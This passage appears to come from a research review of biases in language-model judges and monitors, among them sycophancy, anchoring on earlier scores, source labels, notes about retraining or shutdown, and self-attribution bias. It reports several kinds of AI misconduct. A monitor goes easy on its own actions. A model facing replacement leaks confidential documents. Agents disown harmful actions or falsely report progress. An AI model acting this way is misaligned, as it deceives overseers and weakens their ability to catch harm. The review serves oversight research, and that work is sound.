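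Kim and Khashabi's judges show the opposite pattern. They correct fewer wrong answers and abandon far fewer correct ones, so extra reasoning is probably not the main thing protecting their correct answers. The inference is limited because Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters and were challenged without being given an argument to evaluate.

The judge also has no user to please, but this may not explain the difference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this explanation on four much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They added a false claim from the user to factual questions and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The claim shifted the answers by a similar amount whoever would see them. The researchers checked separately that the models understood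 who would see the answer and used this information when it was relevant.

Whether models followed a claim depended more on its source than on the audience. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a false claim more often when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Kim and Khashabi's judging prompt presents the contrary argument as one of two anonymous responses, so it may protect the model by removing the user as the argument's source rather than as its audience.

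The newer models show the same trade-off between resisting mistakes and accepting corrections. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to users, the models also followed reliable sources less.

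Having an audience may affect a model's verdict more when the verdict is about the user personally. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent assessments of Reddit posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The replies were more agreeable or more noncommittal than the assessments. On posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, every model's verdicts differed significantly between the two settings.

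A model may get some of this protection without being made a judge. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) reports that having the model take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in a debate scenario.

We can therefore attribute to the role only the effect of the whole change from answering a user to comparing two anonymous responses. Researchers would have to vary the parts of that change separately to find out which ones matter. For instance, a user could ask the model to analyse both its earlier answer and the rebuttal before deciding, and a judging prompt could attribute one of the two responses to a user.

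### Judging a speaker instead of a statement

A judge can still defer to the people whose words it reads. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) asked models to check the same answer in two forms. In one, the prompt stated that the answer to a question was correct and asked, "Is this statement correct?" In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the prompt asked whether Speaker 2 was correct. One model rejected the statement that archaeologists spend most of their time digging, calling it overly simple, but accepted the same answer when Speaker 2 gave it.

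Such shifts can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of correct statements and rejects 80% of incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. When speakers make the same claims, it accepts 75% of the correct ones and rejects 65% of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is still 70%, but it now accepts 15 points more of both kinds. Rabbani and colleagues measure this with

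$$\text{deference score} = \Delta_{\text{correct}} - \Delta_{\text{incorrect}},$$

where each Δ is the change in accuracy on that kind of claim when a speaker makes it. Here the score is 15 − (−15) = 30. A positive score means that the judge agrees with speakers more than with statements, and a negative score means that it agrees with them less.

Across five models and ten domains, the average size of the score was 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The score adds two shifts, so if half of the claims are correct, 15.9 points means that the share of claims a judge accepts changed by about 8 points.

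An overall score can hide opposite shifts. In the January version of the paper, which covers four models, GPT-4o scored −1.1 overall, but −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The correct verdicts for the Reddit posts are doubtful, because Rabbani and colleagues took the community's view of the poster and assumed that the opposite held for the other party. This doesn't affect the score, which adds up the increase in agreement with two opposite claims and so stays the same whichever claim counts as correct.

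The direction of the effect also varies between models. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) had already found that a similar change of wording made GPT-4o-mini more agreeable and Llama-8B-Instruct too critical.

Rabbani and colleagues tested what triggers deference in GPT-4o-mini by changing the speakers' labels on one set of factual questions. With the labels "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", the model's deference score was 28.0. Names suggesting a different gender or ethnicity made little difference. Labelling the second speaker "User" raised the score slightly, to 29.5, while the label "LLM" (large language model) lowered it to 11.8. The researchers describe this 17.7-point difference as a swing from deference to scepticism, but a score of 11.8 still indicates some deference. If the result holds for other models, an overseer told that it is reading a model's work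 should be less deferential than one told that it is reading a person's.

The models were judging in every condition, so these experiments don't measure the effect of the judging role itself. They show that a model can defer to people even when it has no user of its own, and that a few words in a judging prompt can change its verdicts. Correcting the problem is difficult. Instructing Qwen-2.5-7B to be honest cut its score on the nine standard datasets from 33.8 to 10.4, but did not make it more accurate and made it too sceptical on three of them. Training it to give consistent verdicts raised its accuracy on those datasets by 22 points, but the trained model agreed with everything on the Reddit posts.

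### Confident answers as tie-breakers

The success of "The answer should be C" raises the question of whether judges are also swayed by confident wording. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) re-examined the common finding that judges penalise hedged answers, such as those that begin with "I think" or "probably". In their 80-item pilot, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of correct confident answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Some of the hedged answers were badly worded, especially in Hindi. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 5,120 short answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English, the judge accepted 99.8% of the correct confident answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones.

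The judge still preferred confidence when it compared two answers, but almost never over correctness. When both answers were correct, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. It did not avoid ties in general, since it declared one in 1,134 of 1,280 cases when both answers were wrong. When a correct hedged answer was paired with a wrong confident one, it chose the wrong answer in only two of 1,280 cases.

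The judge always had a reference answer, which made errors easy to spot. The reference may also explain the preference, because a confident short answer looks more like it. Hedging can still lower scores when a grader has to assess quality more broadly. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that models grading job-interview answers gave confident answers an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Interviewers may have reasons to value confidence, so this gap isn't necessarily an error.

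Neither test compares a judge with a model in conversation. Kim and Khashabi's users won with unsupported assertions against models that had no reference answer, while Datta and Baitalik's judge always had one. The contrast between 84.5% and two cases in 1,280 is therefore weak evidence about which role is more vulnerable to confident text.

### Arguments that match the judge's beliefs

A judge that resists other people's claims may rely too heavily on its own beliefs. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither contains any argument. All 15 models favoured claims that matched what they had learned in training, by up to 3.4 points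 on average. Telling them to judge only the rhetoric did not remove the bias on harmful claims and misinformation.

To rule out the possibility that these ratings are justified because true claims really are more persuasive, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model on 1,002 invented documents praising a fictional Dr Soriel Anvik. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, although there was no fact about him that could make the claim true. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. The average shifts were smaller, mostly between 1 and 2 points, but they show that training can change how a model rates an argument by changing what it believes about the subject.

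The same bias appeared when models graded essays and debates. Gemma-2-9b marked well-written essays down by 3.4 points when their conclusions were harmful. In debates where both sides used the same speech structure, the side defending the true claim scored 0.36 to 2.22 points higher, depending on the judge.

The judges learned these beliefs in training. Most of the beliefs are useful in conversation, since an assistant should say that bleach does not cure COVID-19, but they cause errors when a judge has to assess something other than truth. They may also help explain why Kim and Khashabi's judges accepted fewer corrections. One of the two answers was the judge's own, so the reasoning in that answer probably matched the judge's existing beliefs, whether or not it was correct.

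Asking for an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasons models gave for rating bare assertions highly and found that in 88% of cases the model had noticed the lack of evidence and given a high score anyway. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of the conditions they tested across fact-checking, essays and debates. With OLMo-3-7B as the debate judge, the true side's advantage on harmful topics grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

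## Judges shown earlier scores, source labels and consequences

A model judging an answer may also see the score an earlier draft received, a label describing the author, or a note about what will happen if the score is low. Several experiments have kept the answer fixed and changed only this surrounding text, and in most of them the verdicts changed too. None tested the same models in another role, so we have to compare their results with findings from outside judging. We also have to ask how often judges see such text in practice.

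### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality for four kinds of task: summaries, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. In the first condition, the prompt gave no information about earlier rounds. In the second, it identified the text as a revision. In the third, it also included an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from the range below 4. Of the 192,000 evaluations, 185,271 produced usable scores.

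Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first, by more than the choice of texts is likely to explain. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B.

| Judge | Change in score (0–5 scale) | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
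| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average fall was about a quarter of a point. It was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other tasks.

GPT-4.1 may respond partly to the prior score itself and partly to being told that an earlier version failed. On one piece of creative writing, its probability of starting its score with a "5" fell from 93% to almost zero whether the prior score was 1 or 3.9. Under pure anchoring, the lower prior score should have pulled its verdict down further. On one summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. The attempt number could also have contributed, since it appeared only in the third condition.

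The judges could not know that the prior scores were random. In a real pipeline an earlier score usually carries some information, so giving it some weight is not necessarily a mistake, but doing so tends to preserve wrong verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on 441 items from a company's system for checking message campaigns, which people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without any metadata, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. For the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label instead, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

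Across both groups, GPT-4.1 without metadata was right about 49% of the time, almost exactly as often as the old classifier, so there was little reason to prefer its reading to a label from that classifier. But every label in the test was wrong, so the test measured only the harm from following wrong labels, not the benefit of following correct ones.

Neither asking for step-by-step analysis of each criterion nor warning the judge to disregard earlier scores worked reliably. On a single summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the score from tracking the size of the prior score, but the overall drop remained. It worked better on items the classifier had labelled correctly, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without a wrong label. On items the classifier had mislabelled, the warned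 judge still corrected only 22.5% of errors when it saw the old label, compared with 29.7% when it didn't. Leaving the metadata out is the surest remedy, where the workflow allows it.

Other experiments also find that numbers in the prompt or the material being scored shift scores. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) put a number from 0 to 10 into images that six models then scored, and reports that the number accounted for 18–77% of the variation in their scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) added a reference answer marked "Score 5" to the prompts of five judges, which changed 35–49% of their scores. This is weaker evidence of anchoring, because the reference answer itself could have changed the scores. Listing the scoring guide from 5 down to 1 also changed 20–46% of the judges' scores.

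### Anchoring outside judging

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked eleven models ordinary questions, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the number. They used a high and a low figure for each question and calculated

$$\text{anchoring index} = \left|\frac{\text{median answer after high figure} - \text{median answer after low figure}}{\text{high figure} - \text{low figure}}\right|.$$

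An index of 0 means the figure made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the figures did. People usually score about 0.4 to 0.6. The models averaged between 0.28 and 0.62. Across this test and a second one, in which the prompt mentioned an irrelevant number such as a slot machine result, models showed clear anchoring on 22–61% of questions.

GPT-4.1's scores rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score. This is the same kind of ratio as GPT-4o's index of 0.34 on ordinary questions, and slightly lower. The models are different and the judging figure comes from one summary, but these figures give no sign that judging strengthens anchoring.

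Three models appear in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 anchored on the fewest ordinary questions of the three (25%) but lowered its scores the most as a judge. Llama-3.1-8B anchored on 35% of questions and barely changed its scores as a judge, while Qwen2.5-7B anchored on 40% and lowered its scores by 0.23 points. A model's anchoring on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour as a judge. We can't subtract one result from the other, because Huang and colleagues compared high figures with low ones, while Kapetanovic and colleagues compared a low score with none.

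*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* gives a model the same figure twice, once as the output of a random number generator and once as a reliable source's estimate. A better comparison would give both versions to a judge and to a model answering questions. This would separate a tendency to move towards any number from the reasonable use of evidence, and show whether either differs between roles.

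A number can have a much stronger effect when the instructions state it as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models how many errors a passage contained and asked them to find those errors. The stated number was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. Across 123 passages, this difference of four changed the number of errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7 in the GPT and Claude models, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 in the two Gemini models. In one passage, GPT-4o reached the stated total of six by adding five unsupported errors to one real one. The models may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt did not allow for a different count.

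The judging role contributes most clearly by exposing the model to earlier scores, which pipelines can pass along automatically. These scores also tend to be skewed in one direction. If a pipeline sends back only rejected drafts, as in the workflow that Kapetanovic and colleagues imitate, the next judge sees only failing scores. A general tendency to anchor on earlier scores then makes the judge too strict. Earlier approvals could make a judge too lenient, for example if a monitor mistakes one for permission.

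### Notes about what a verdict will lead to

Some information, such as the consequences of a verdict, can reach only a model that gives verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what their verdicts would mean for the model under evaluation. They collected 1,520 fixed responses, including good answers, subtly harmful or flawed ones, refusals and openly harmful text. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled each response safe or unsafe, both without a note and with each of three short notes. One note said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

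On average, all three notes made the judges more lenient. This is surprising for the deployment note, which gives a reason to be careful. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses labelled unsafe fell by an average of about three percentage points on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Averaging the individual results in their appendix gives smaller falls.

| Note | Reported average change | Average from the individual results | DeepSeek-R1, subtly harmful responses, HarmBench | DeepSeek-R1, subtly harmful responses, WildGuard |
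|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −3.0 | −2.2 | −7.1 | −1.5 |
| Shutdown | −2.6 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −6.5 |
| Deployment | −3.0 | −1.2 | −9.8 | +2.4 |

The headline result is the 9.8-point fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%. But with the same note, the same judge became slightly stricter on the same kind of response from WildGuard. Of the 72 results on the two benchmarks, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 did not change. Each judge assessed each response once per condition, and Gupta and colleagues compared all three notes with the same run without a note. If a judge happened to call more responses unsafe in the run without a note, it would seem more lenient under every note.

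The leniency is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The retraining and shutdown notes also described the evaluation as part of a safety programme or audit, and no condition included an unrelated note for comparison. The judges may have reacted to the mention of safety, or to any extra text marked as important, rather than to the consequences.

Judgments of subtly harmful and flawed responses usually shifted most. This fits earlier work reviewed in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which found that models resist anchors when they are confident and follow them when they are unsure, whether or not their own answer is right. Leniency can also reduce false alarms. With the shutdown note, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged fewer good HarmBench answers (7.3% instead of 10.0%), but it missed more openly harmful ones (8% instead of 4%). The note seems to have made the judge require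 more evidence before calling a response unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces from 4,560 judgments for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. The search relied on keywords, including common words such as "production" and "consequence". Thousands of traces about harmful requests would probably contain some of these words, so the search may have missed text. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the judgments. And if the note changed only a few verdicts in a hundred, in most cases there was no influence for the trace to show.

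Only a model that gives verdicts can receive a note about their consequences, so this exposure comes with the oversight role. It is unknown whether the role also makes the model more susceptible to such a note. Researchers could test this by asking the same model to edit the harmful parts out of each response, with and without the note, and checking whether it leaves more of the harmful parts in when the note is present.

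### Labels for source, date and author

Judges also respond to labels that describe where an answer came from. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, the prompt gave each text a made-up label, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

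They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. Their tables instead report how much more often the judge picks the first text under one labelling than under the other. If a judge picks the first text in 65 of 100 pairs when it has the newer date and in 35 when it has the older one, the reported shift is 30 points. More than 30 verdicts could have changed, because changes in favour of the older text cancel out changes in favour of the newer one. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's written reasons that mention the label. The table gives the results for stories.

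| Judge | Newer over older | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author | Highest acknowledgment rate for these labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. The judges also tended to favour texts by older authors.

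Some of these preferences are easier to defend for factual explanations, since a recent account of a scientific question is more likely to be correct. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both relied on dates more for explanations than for stories (30 points compared with 16 for GPT-4o, and 37 compared with 14 for Llama 3 70B). Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons for choosing between explanations but only 13% for stories, so some judges disclose such influences when the label seems relevant. The judges were asked for only a brief reason, which left little room to list every influence.

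Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which models answering ordinary questions also followed hidden hints without mentioning them. Both the reliance on labels and the failure to report it therefore seem to come from the underlying model rather than the judging role, although nobody has measured them in the same model both as a judge and when answering ordinary questions.

When judges confer, one judge's title can serve as a source label for another. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss, over 12 turns, which of two texts was better. One agent represented the general public and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or expert. On one set of 80 examples, with GPT-4o as both agents, the public agent's agreement with the titled agent's first verdict rose by about 8 percentage points by the fourth turn when the title suggested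 expertise or personal respect. It rose by less than 2 points when the title suggested formal power. This is a difference of about five examples. When the titled agent rated the two texts equally, the public agent didn't move towards its view.

The public agent always faced a titled partner in these conversations, so some of its shifts in position may come from seeing a firm opinion. The titled agents also tended to hold their positions more than the public agent did. Judges on a panel also see each other's opinions, and titles may make some of them harder to persuade.

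People use source labels as well. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people and eight models rated how far they trusted answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o. The people gave an average of 3.80 out of 5 to answers labelled as human and 3.67 to answers labelled as AI-generated. All eight models also rated answers higher when they were labelled as human. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o-mini deferred less to a speaker labelled as a language model. The actual author affected people's ratings more than the label did, and people trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' answers.

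In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human-written, but 2.40 when they had no label. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were judges in both experiments, so the role can't explain why labels affected them in only one. The question they had to answer is a more likely explanation, because who wrote a health answer is relevant to whether one should trust it, but not to whether an argument is valid.

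## Models reviewing their own actions

A label naming the author can shift a judge's score. An agent checking its own work can tell who the author is without a label, because the work is in its earlier turns. Coding agents review their own changes before anyone merges them, and assistants with tools decide whether their own next step is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared how models rated an action in their own earlier turns with how they rated the same action in a new conversation. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own output. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

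### The same action in three places

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's turns from its own. Khullar and colleagues put an action in three different places in this text and had the model rate it. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contains the action and asks for a rating. In the next-turn format, the model's reply contains the action, and the user's next message asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, one reply from the model contains both the action and the rating.

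Researchers can also paste any text into the model's side of the conversation, which let them vary the real author separately from the apparent one. Sometimes a model rated an action it had produced, and sometimes it rated one presented as its own but produced by another model or a person.

Both coding tasks used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. In the first, models wrote a patch (a proposed code change) and rated its correctness out of 10, and the project's tests determined whether it worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that some patches would be plausible but wrong. In the second, they planted comments in the code, written as if by the project's maintainers, with requests for insecure code such as database queries open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked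 models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. Because all these patches were insecure, this task measures missed faults but not false alarms.

There were also two computer-use tasks. The first had 200 prepared scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails and the rest ranging from fake technical support to legitimate system notifications. In the second, a model facing replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The main comparisons cover ten models released by August 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of GPT-5 and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

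### How far the ratings moved

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. Counting each tie as half an error, GPT-5 misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in a new conversation, 8 in 100 in the next turn and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

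The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, so a developer who notices the leniency can't fully correct it by requiring a higher score.

In one of the security settings, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a compromised patch when the patch appeared as its own work. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. Such lenient reversals were uncommon, but reversals toward a harsher rating were 5 to 10 times rarer. If ordinary inconsistency produces equal numbers of reversals in both directions, it would account for about 10–20% of the lenient ones, and self-attribution for the rest.

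In the computer-use tasks, models sometimes refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. Khullar and colleagues left these cases out, so their computer-use results cover cases where the model accepted the action as its own, and give little indication of how often a model would disown it.

### Telling a model that it wrote the action

Khullar and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that models favour work they believe to be theirs. They presented the insecure patches in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, attributing the patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings moved well outside this range when the patch appeared in the model's own turn.

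When Anthropic tested Claude models as graders for its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, it also found some favouritism towards transcripts attributed to Claude. It told each grader that either Claude or another company's leading model had produced a transcript, although a weaker Claude model had produced them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the supposed Claude transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The smaller Haiku 4.5 favoured them more, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude.

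Stated authorship matters more in some tasks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a shared list. Labeling a set "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. The shift appeared in all ten models. The conflict with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it seems, since 0.4 points is about 7% of the scale and their half-point margin is 5% of theirs. A story selection also has no correct rating, which leaves more room for a label to affect the score.

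Telling a model that it wrote something can also affect its answers when it isn't overseeing anything. *Who Flips?* (2026) presents models with arguments against their answers. When the prompt added that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session, models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average, and the rate rose for all seven models.

### Other models' actions and longer reasoning

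Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches by every other model in the same formats. Ratings were inflated mostly when a model rated its own work, and the effect was often weak or absent for other models' work. This is evidence against the explanation that the baseline prompt just sounds harsher than a follow-up question, which should change ratings by the same amount whoever wrote the action. When essays the models hadn't written were presented as their own, seven of the ten models rated them lower on average, and Gemma 3 27B lowered its ratings by 2.4 points.

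The effect also appeared in the 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, even though the researchers, not the models, had supplied the actions. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers forced them to click it.

In the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when a model's own work appeared in its own turn. Neither condition had much effect alone. GPT-5 judged its own patches accurately in a new conversation, and models mostly judged other models' patches accurately when these appeared in their own turn. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise what they have just written. A commenter on their LessWrong forum post, *Self attribution bias: when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, wondered how much of the effect comes from the work leading up to the action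 and how much from having the content in the conversation twice. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning before it rated the security of its code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, possibly because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced itself.

This leniency resembles collusion, in which a monitor deliberately covers for another copy of itself, but Khullar and colleagues think deliberate scheming is very unlikely here. A monitor's leniency toward its own actions is therefore only weak evidence that the model is scheming, and a monitor that is not scheming can still be unsafe.

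### Why tests on stored examples overrate these monitors

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of stored actions, because a set labeled once can be used for many models. Another model or a person usually produced those actions. Such a test can match the live system's prompt format exactly and still miss most of the bias, because the live monitor reviews actions it has just written itself.

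When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the next-turn and same-turn formats. GPT-5 scored 0.92 and 0.89 on the same patches, which it had written. The two results come from different monitors, but GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a new conversation, so the gap is not simply due to GPT-5 being a worse judge of code. A developer who relied on the stored-example result would expect about 1 misranked pair in 100, but the actual number would be 8 to 11.

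The developer may also set the alarm at the wrong level. Suppose a monitor gives 95 of 100 stored harmful actions a risk score of 6 or more, so the developer sets the alarm at 6. In live use, the agent takes 100 equally harmful actions, but the monitor scores each one two points lower because the actions are its own. If 30 of them would have scored 6 or 7 in a new conversation, the monitor now misses those as well, and catches 65 instead of 95.

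The stored set measures the monitor's error rate on a different type of input from the one it sees in live use. To test the monitor properly, developers need to let the model act, ask it to rate its action in the same conversation, and check the rating against an independent label. Researchers who study "confessions", in which a model finishes a task and then reports on its own conduct, use the next-turn format and, according to the LessWrong post, test it on the model's own live behaviour.

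Long-running agents can fail completely at judging their own work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly changed its work and reported whether each change was an improvement. It claimed an improvement every time, so a system that relied on its reports accepted every change. The judge used for comparison was a separate, stronger model, so the results can't show how much it would have helped to have the same model judge the changes in a new conversation.

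### Moving the action to a new conversation

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. This was their baseline, in which GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own patches. It takes more compute than asking a follow-up question in the agent's conversation, which can reuse the computation already done there.

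Other evidence that reviewing in a new conversation helps is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. A reviewer that saw only the finished work found 27.1% of the errors, and one that also saw the production history found 28.3%. The first raised fewer false alarms, so its F1 score was slightly higher (28.6% to 27.1%), but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.26). Reviewing in a new conversation did clearly beat reviewing a second time in the same session, which scored 21.7%.

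Song's test differs from Khullar and colleagues' in ways that could hide the bias. The errors in Song's test were not the model's own, and the bias is weaker for work that the model didn't produce. Each review also ran in a separate process with an empty context, so the history probably reached the reviewer as supplied text rather than as its own turns. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the reviewer with the history could also see the original request. Seeing what the user had asked for may help a reviewer find faults, offsetting some of the harm from the rest of the history.

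Reviewing an action in a new conversation removes the bias caused by the action's position in the original one. It doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, and the model may still miss the kinds of mistakes it makes when writing.

### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias is a change in how a model rates one fixed action. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text written by itself or its own model family over other text, even in a new conversation with no names attached. It could arise if a judge favours its own style. In the coding experiments, models showed little sign of self-preference, since they rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches in the baseline format.

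Self-preference is easy to overestimate, because a judge may choose its own answer when that answer is better or when it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) accounted for both possibilities. They looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. The table gives the average probability that a judge voted for the worse answer. The second column of percentages is calculated from the other two.

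| Judge | Test | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments and found that judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of their apparent bias toward their own answers. Only the remainder is evidence of self-preference. After this correction, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some judges, such as Gemma 2 9B, still substantially preferred their own answers.

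Two further studies from 2026 found no clear self-preference when judges had something definite to check answers against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered one fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions. For example, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged every answer against the originals, without knowing who had written it. For each answer, they compared the verdict of the model that had written it with the verdicts of the other two judges:

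$$\text{same-model effect} = \text{author's verdict} - \frac{\text{second judge's verdict} + \text{third judge's verdict}}{2}.$$

When answers contained the planted error, models flagged errors in their own answers an average of 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did. The 95% interval ran from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often.

This average combines −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. These differences mostly reflect how strict each judge was in general, rather than large biases cancelling out. Gemini was the strictest judge overall, by about the same margin as on its own answers.

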